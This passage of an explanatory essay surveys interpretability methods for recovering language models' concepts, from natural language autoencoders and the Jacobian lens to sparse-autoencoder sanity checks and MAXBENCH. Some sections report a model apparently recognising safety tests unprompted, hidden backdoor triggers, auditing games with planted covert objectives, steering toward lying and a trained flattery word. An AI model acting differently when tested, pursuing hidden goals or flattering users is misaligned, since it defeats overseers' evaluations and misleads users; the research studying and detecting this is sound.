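The Claude autoencoders did better than that, at least on broad themes. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source the text never mentions. False claims were common, and remained roughly as common throughout training. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes.

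### Editing a description to test its meaning

These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can look up. To test a claim about what the model is computing, one option is to edit the words and see whether the model's behaviour changes as a reader of English would expect.

Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked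 only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

This could mean only that the push made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't introduce any number or the word "odd". So "reward" and "penalty" seem to have had roughly their ordinary meanings in the description. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

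When no such edit is available, researchers can change the model's situation and check whether the descriptions change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this check on descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety test. They read descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions (two sessions, both about designing tests). For 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, including seven evaluations in which the model never mentioned being tested. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same for all of them. The descriptions therefore seem to track something real, though a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

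Descriptions can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

These descriptions are limited as an account of an ontology mainly because each one covers a single activation. A description may mention several concepts, but it doesn't give their geometry or the algorithm that uses them. A collection of such descriptions is closer to Chalmers's thought log than to a map of the model's concepts.

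### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* produces single words instead of paragraphs, but it ties those words more directly to the model's behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

They start by asking how a tiny change to an activation would affect the network's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian lists these effects. They average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

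$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The lens multiplies $h_{\ell,t}$, the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, by $J_\ell$ and then by the vectors the model uses to score its next token. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the lens's description of the activation.

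Averaging over texts matters because a single text can give a misleading label. Suppose we strengthen one direction in four texts. The first is a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and strengthening the direction there raises the score of "spider" by 2 and of "eight" by 4. In the other three texts, it raises "spider" by 2 and leaves "eight" unchanged. If we used only the first text, we would label the direction "eight". The averages are 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so the lens labels it "spider", which is the concept the model used to reach the answer.

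The lens gives each token its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these directions can produce any activation, but usually only about 25 of them are noticeably active at once. The *J-space* is the set of activations that a few of these directions (typically at most 25) can produce when added with positive strengths.

### Changing a word the model never produced

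When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's strength along the "spider" direction with its strength along the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

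The same swap can affect many computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping concepts worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected, so the model may represent them in some other way.

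To test whether these results depended on the J-space in particular, the team built a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from texts that implied the concept. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer as expected in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space part fixed. So for hidden steps that have a name, the lens finds a small part of the activation that has most of the effect on the answer.

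Nearly all of this evidence comes from Claude, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### What happens outside the J-space

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so most of the activity is elsewhere. Its share of the model's concepts could be different, because a few strong concepts could cause most of the variance. The team's experiments give some idea of what the activity outside the J-space does.

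In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. To continue the passage, the model therefore uses information about the passage's language that the swap didn't change.

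Line breaking is an even clearer case. As we saw, Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters along a curve in activation space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave a newer Claude model a similar task and found no number words in the lens while it was breaking lines. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect on where the lines ended. When they asked the model how long a line was, number words appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently count characters without using number words and turn the count into a word when a question requires one.

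The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, and translation and summarising became much worse. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. The researchers compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, a proposed store in the human brain whose contents are available to many processes at once, while routine processing happens elsewhere. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

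### Whether a verbal account could be complete

The J-space contains what the model is ready to put into words, but people can describe at least some of the other 90%, including processes that the model can't report. For example, "the number of characters since the last line break" describes the curve in plain English. Researchers found this description by studying the computation, much as scientists can describe how the eye works although nobody can observe this by introspection.

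Natural language autoencoders also seem to put far more into words than the J-space does, scoring 0.6 to 0.8 compared with its 10%, though the figures aren't directly comparable. The J-space method adds up the fixed directions of about 25 words, while the autoencoder uses hundreds of tokens and a large network to interpret them. Some of the autoencoder's score may also come from quoting the input. Still, the gap suggests that a short list of words misses much that longer text can preserve.

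Part of the problem is grammar, because the lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. The same limitation would apply to "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". The lens also has no single direction for a phrase such as "prompt injection", so it shows two separate words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues have developed extensions for phrases but expect that better ones are possible. At some positions, they couldn't make sense of the top words.

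Other concepts may be hard to describe even in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can hold information that it can't express in language. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it. A description would then need pictures, formulas or examples alongside the words. This may not be a drawback for the character count, which is easier to understand from a drawing of the curve than from a paragraph.

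### Teaching chess players a machine's concepts

Most of the concepts so far already had names. The chess program AlphaZero is a better place to look for unnamed ones. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so unlike a language model, it can't have picked up its concepts from people's writing, though it shares the rules of chess with human players.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge. They then showed four top grandmasters prototypical positions for these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't have, but that people can learn it.

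This approach doesn't need a name or definition for the concept. The grandmasters show what they have learned by choosing better moves, which is also what AlphaZero uses the concept for. This test is more demanding than asking people whether a label sounds right, since someone can agree with a label and still be unable to use the concept.

Four players is a small sample, however, and players can get better at a type of puzzle just by practising it. A comparison group that practised on equally hard positions without the concept would help to separate the effect of practice from the effect of learning the concept. The players might also have learned a human concept that leads to the same moves, as the grid player does in number scrabble. To test this, researchers would need positions where the two concepts lead to different moves. The method also requires experts who are already close to the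 machine's level, and a task where everyone agrees on what counts as a good answer. Neither would be available for a language model's concept of a trustworthy source.

### Inventing a word and asking the model what it means

People often coin a word, such as "doomscrolling", for a new concept. In *neologism learning*, researchers do the same for a language model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. Training changes only each new word's embedding, the numbers that represent it in the network's input.

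To teach a model a new word for one-sentence answers, for instance, researchers added "Give me a ___ answer" to various questions, with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with a one-sentence answer. Training made these answers more likely than the model's usual long ones. The model's answers averaged 42.9 sentences without the new word and about two with it. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed 98% of the gap.

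The team then asked the model what the word meant, although its training had included no definitions. For a word trained on wrong answers, the model described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Such a description could be a guess, so the researchers replaced the new word with the description and checked whether the model still behaved in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. The table shows how much of the gap between normal answers and the training examples each version closed:

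| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The averages over all seven tested concepts were 92%, 83% and 39%. The row for "like" shows that a model can follow a concept well and still describe it badly. A more powerful model wrote the longer descriptions from Gemma's answers to a twelve-part questionnaire, and it could have noticed Gemma's behaviour in those answers instead of relying on what Gemma reported about the word.

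A high score doesn't guarantee a good translation. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but a person who read the description would expect gibberish, not a fluent answer with a false date in it. The test measured only how wrong the answers were, so it couldn't distinguish gibberish from fluent wrong answers.

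### Synonyms that work only for machines

Hewitt and colleagues trained one word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, its list included "lack". This makes little sense to an English speaker, but the prompt "Give me a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer of a much larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering.

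We don't know how widely these synonyms are shared. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may have learned from similar data, so a model from another company might not respond to "lack" in the same way.

Researchers have to test a description of a concept in two ways, by checking what it does to the model and what people expect after reading it. The machine-only synonym "lack" passes the first test but would mislead a person. A label like "lying" in the first example is easy to understand but doesn't match what the concept does.

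Neologism learning is also limited as a way to recover an ontology. Researchers choose the examples that define each word, so the method shows that the model can learn a concept, not that it already had the concept. But the method can name something that has no everyday word. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt included the word, compared with 28% when it included five examples instead. They trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, and Gemma could follow combinations of the three, though less reliably. A person could also use the new word in a request, but would probably need to see many of the resulting answers before they could predict the next one.

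## Tests of whether a recovered ontology is correct and complete

An account of a model's ontology can list a concept that the model doesn't use, or miss one that it does. Suppose a model uses ten concepts, and a dictionary lists eight, six of them right. The dictionary's *precision*, the share of its entries that are right, is 6/8 or 75%. Its *recall*, also called coverage, is the share of the model's concepts that it includes, which is 6/10 or 60%.

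An account of a network's ontology can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. A list of every direction anyone could think of would miss very little, but most of its entries would be false. If the network had ten concepts, a list containing only one carefully tested concept would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

Nobody knows the full set of concepts in a large language model, but researchers can still check a recovered ontology for false entries. They can apply the same method to a network that has no learned concepts, to see whether it still produces entries, or remove a listed concept from the model's activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Missing concepts are harder to detect because they have no entries to test. To count them, researchers need a system whose concepts they already know, usually because they put them there.

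### Dictionaries from networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so a dictionary from one should fail any test that detects learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made random versions of each model by replacing its weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They also used the models' weights from before training. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on all these networks.

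Another language model wrote a description of each of 100 entries sampled from each dictionary. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared.

This control suggests why the random networks did so well. In a random network, the word "papers" still produces similar activations each time, so a dictionary can have an entry for it. One entry responded to "papers" in texts about sandpaper, essays and vehicle documents. This pattern in the activations is real and easy to describe, but the network can't use it for anything sensible, because the network's predictions are worthless.

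Automatic descriptions can also make such entries sound more abstract than they are. In another random network, an entry responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description referred to people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. An entry that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some entries covered many tokens while still being easy to describe. In the random networks, it stayed low. The description scores of the two kinds of network were also further apart in small models. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average description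 score doesn't show that dictionaries find something extra in a trained network, and they don't rule out that dictionaries do.

The same control gave a clearer result for board games, where researchers can list facts about the board in advance and check whether a dictionary's entries detect them. Karvonen and colleagues scored dictionaries this way on chess and Othello positions in 2024. According to Heap and colleagues, dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs because a rare word such as "serendipitous" corresponds to a rare concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, where one knight attacks two pieces, may not be rare, and no single move in the record represents it.

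Scoring a dictionary on board positions can reveal both kinds of error, but only relative to the researchers' list of facts. If that list had contained "black" and "white", an Othello dictionary with accurate entries for "mine" and "yours" would have scored badly.

### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the dictionary random instead. Their main experiments used the model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 entries. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted kinds:

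- The entries have fixed random directions, and training adjusts only when each is active.
- The patterns that activate the entries are random, and training adjusts their thresholds and directions.
- The directions can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

Here are the paper's headline results:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
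|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These numbers are less damaging than they look, because the close matches come mostly from the third kind of dictionary, which is less random than it sounds. A layer of this model has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can therefore still move far enough towards nearly any real concept to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

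With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. So learning the directions matters for these two tests.

It mattered much less for detecting a concept from a single entry. At one setting, dictionaries with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. Training could still adjust when their entries were active, which is what the test depends on, so this result is less surprising than it seems. But even entries with random activation patterns scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match any given concept by chance. Researchers who search a large dictionary for the best match to "sentiment" and find a fairly good one have therefore learned little about the model.

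Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They suggest using the restricted dictionaries as a minimum standard, since clearly beating them would be better evidence that a new method finds real features. That seems right, although beating a random dictionary would not show that any particular entry is correct.

### What interventions add

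The editing test in the table is an intervention. Researchers run the model on "Paris", replace some of the active entries' values with those for "Tokyo", and put the result back into the model. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language people speak there. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others.

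This test shows that the entries can affect the output, which a description can't show. But a training procedure chooses which entries to swap by picking those that give the best result. This may partly explain why dictionaries with random directions do as well as they do.

Steering is weaker evidence of what a model normally does, because it often pushes an entry far outside its usual range. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned critique of dictionary features, puts typical steering strengths at five to ten times normal activation. A small example shows the problem. Suppose $z$ is the strength of an entry labelled "deception", and a later step in the network computes

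$$\text{ReLU}(z - 4)$$

In ordinary text, $z$ is always between 0 and 2, so this step outputs 0 and the entry has no effect. If a researcher raises $z$ to 10, the output is 6, and the model may start to lie. The experiment would show that pushing along this direction can make the model lie, but not that the model uses the direction when it lies on its own.

Removing the entry is a better test of normal use. If we set $z$ to 0 in this example, nothing changes, which correctly suggests that the model doesn't need the entry. If removing an entry changes the output more than removing a random direction of the same size does, that is evidence that the model uses the entry. Finding no change is less conclusive, because another part of the model may act as a backup.

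Even if the model uses the entry, "deception" could be the wrong name for it. For example, an entry for formal language would also be active on many lies. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that the entry stays inactive on similar texts without deception, such as sarcasm and fiction, but according to Mechanistic Validity, they rarely do.

Another test replaces a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them, as Leask and colleagues did with GPT-2. This reverses the removal test by keeping only the listed concepts. It is one of the few ways to detect missing concepts in a real language model, though the drop in performance is a poor measure of how many are missing.

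### How to explain 95% of the variance with 2% of the concepts

Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts, each with its own perpendicular direction and a strength of 1 whenever it is present. Twenty of them are common, each appearing in 10% of tokens. The other 980 are rare, each appearing in one token in 10,000. If the concepts occur independently, one that appears with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the activations:

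$$\text{common: } 20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.8 \qquad \text{rare: } 980 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.098$$

An account that lists only the twenty common concepts explains about 95% of the variance (1.8 / 1.898) but covers just 2% of the concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap with real autoencoders and artificial data. They created 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 planted features, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were active on about 6% of examples, and the rarest on only about three in a million. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the right number of entries and the right number active at once. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

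Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, as the theory of Peng and colleagues predicts. Finding the rest would improve an autoencoder's training objective very little, because the rarest half of the features together account for only about 0.7% of all feature activity in this experiment.

Recovery could fail even when no feature was rare. In another version of the experiment, every feature was equally common. Three of the autoencoders still explained about 67% of the variance, but one of those three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. Almost every entry in its list was false, and almost every real feature was missing. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the data contained enough information to recover them.

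How many planted features an autoencoder recovers also depends on how many there are per dimension. Heap and colleagues put 512 features into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and a standard autoencoder recovered them almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension instead of two, and nobody knows which ratio is closer to that of a real language model.

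Korznikov and colleagues argue that features would be even harder to recover from real activations, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. They may be right, but their features also had random directions, while a trained network can arrange its directions to reduce interference, which might make recovery easier. Tests on artificial data can show that a method fails under particular conditions, but they can't measure what share of a real model's concepts the method has found.

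### Recovering all the values of a concept

An account can also be incomplete within a single concept. For example, a direction that makes a model write about dogs doesn't capture its whole concept of animals. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on six concepts with many values (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models from three families.

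The benchmark doesn't assume that a concept has a particular shape. Each method uses examples to find a region of activation space, such as a line, a flat surface or a curve, that is supposed to represent the concept. The researchers then pick random points from that region. For each point $s$, they move the model's activation $h$ part of the way towards it,

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)h + \alpha s$$

and read what the model writes in answer to an unrelated request.

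Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 2 on four measures. Two of the measures correspond to the two kinds of error. The concept score measures whether the answers mention the concept, so it falls if the region includes points that mean something else. The diversity score measures how many different values appear, and how evenly. The other two measure how fluent the answers are and how well they follow the original request.

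The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, which punishes a low score on any of them. If every answer mentions an animal, but the animal is nearly always a dog, the scores might be 2, 2, 2 and 0.5. The ordinary average would be about 1.6, but the harmonic mean is

$$\frac{4}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{0.5}} \approx 1.14$$

These are some of the results for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, averaged over the concepts:

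| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Flat region from differences between the values' averages | 1.59 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 |
| One direction from the difference in averages | 1.04 |
| Entries from a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 |
| Asking the model to mention the concept | 0.98 |

On this model, random points around the right centre did better than carefully chosen dictionary entries. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that the region's centre may matter at least as much as the directions in which it extends. The random points did much worse in the other three models, so the directions seem to matter more there.

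The autoencoder scores low partly because of how the benchmark uses it. The autoencoder's points come from a region centred on zero, while the best methods start from the concept's average activation. The flat-region methods lost much of their advantage when the researchers removed this starting point. It would be fairer to compare them with dictionary entries that also started from the average activation.

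Curves worked well for the concepts where the researchers could fit them. For days of the week on Gemma-3-27B, a closed curve scored 1.93 out of 2, the highest of any method, while the autoencoder scored 1.31. Fitting the curve requires knowing the order of the days in advance, so this method would be hard to use on an unfamiliar concept. In the larger models, asking the model directly was also very effective and often beat every intervention.

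The test does measure generalization beyond the examples, which many other tests miss. The researchers withheld some animals, or whole groups such as mammals, when they fitted the regions, then counted how many animals outside the examples appeared in the answers. The best methods produced about 72 such animals on Gemma-3-1B, and the autoencoder produced about 36. This suggests the regions contain more than a list of the examples.

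A high score shows that a region can produce the concept when researchers push the model into it, but not that the model uses the whole region in ordinary text. The researchers also chose all six concepts, so a method could get a perfect score on them while missing thousands of others.

### Searching for one planted objective

An *auditing game* is closer to how safety researchers want to use an ontology. One team trains a language model to have a hidden objective, such as favouring a particular company's products whenever it can do so unnoticed. Other teams, who don't know the objective, try to find it. If a recovered ontology helps them find it in a realistic model, that is practical evidence that the ontology contains something important.

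However, a single success is very weak evidence of coverage. If the planted objective were drawn at random from the model's concepts, a method that covers only 30% of them would still find it 30% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, one success rules out only coverage below 5%. To rule out coverage below about 86%, the method would have to find 20 out of 20 planted items.

The planted objective is also unrepresentative. Developers train it into the model on purpose, often with many examples, so it may be stronger and more separate than a goal that arises by accident. The auditors know there is something to find, whereas in a real audit they wouldn't know whether the model had one hidden objective, several or none, and they might stop after finding the first.

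An audit can also succeed without the ontology, because a team might discover the objective by asking the right questions or reading the training data. To measure what the ontology contributes, the organisers would have to compare teams that have it with equally skilled teams that don't.

Including some models with no planted objective would test for false positives. If auditors report a hidden goal in half of these models, their successes on models that do have one are much weaker evidence that they can detect one. Planting many concepts at different strengths and frequencies would show which kinds a method tends to miss, although planting them might change how the model represents everything else.

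### Models built around a list of concepts

Some developers train a model to use a list of concepts from the start, so that they don't have to recover one afterwards. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a company's report on its own work, describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company used an automated system to label its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model then splits its final activation $h$ into three parts:

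$$h = k + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $k$ is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, $u$ is a similar sum for concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score for each possible token is a linear function of $h$, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

The model computes the leftover $\varepsilon$ as $h - k - u$, so the parts would add up to $h$ exactly even if the concepts were random. The exact split is therefore no evidence that the concepts are right. To judge them, we have to check how small $\varepsilon$ is and what $k$ and $u$ contain.

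According to Guide Labs, the labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to the token scores, measured by absolute size. This share rose with training compute in smaller models, but in this model it was below the 91.9% that the company had projected. The remaining 12.4% does not necessarily measure how incomplete the account is.

The 87.6% includes concepts that were not on the list, so it does not measure the list's own share. Suppose the labelled concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones 6 and the leftover 1. The reported share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, although the list accounts for only an eighth. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's blog post, reports that the model has 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones.

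Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that thousands of the concepts the model learned without labels are easy to name. Examples include British spelling, the word "you" across six languages, and broken Unicode characters. If so, the original list lacked thousands of concepts that people could have included, and the 12.4% probably includes few of them.

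Adding the unlabelled part to the leftover would better measure what the list lacks, but it would still measure how much the missing concepts contribute, not how many there are. Some of the leftover may also be small corrections that make the predictions more accurate, rather than concepts.

The remainder can also be too small, because listed concepts may carry unlisted information. In an example from Guide Labs, the number for "sports" might also encode something about gender. Its whole effect on the token scores would then count as explained, even though the label is incomplete. During training, the company sometimes replaces the model's values for the concepts with the correct labels, which should discourage this. It also had a language model rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. That suggests most labels are at least roughly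 right, but extra information might not show up in a concept's top tokens.

An online discussion of the model *Steerling-8B* raises the worry that this kind of training could make a model look interpretable even though its listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The design rules out the simplest version of this, because the listed concepts add directly to the token scores. But only the final activation is split into listed concepts and a remainder, after the network has done nearly all of its computation. When asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has, a model might use the concept "spider" in its middle layers and pass only "eight" to the final activation. The list could then leave out "spider" even if there were no remainder.

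So the remainder is more useful for comparing versions of one model than for measuring how incomplete its ontology is. Guide Labs could test how informative the remainder is by deliberately leaving several hundred labelled concepts out of training. If the remainder grew by about as much as those concepts normally contribute, and the unlabelled part learned most of them, there would be some reason to trust the remainder as a guide to other missing concepts. If it hardly changed, the model would probably be representing the omitted concepts under other labels.
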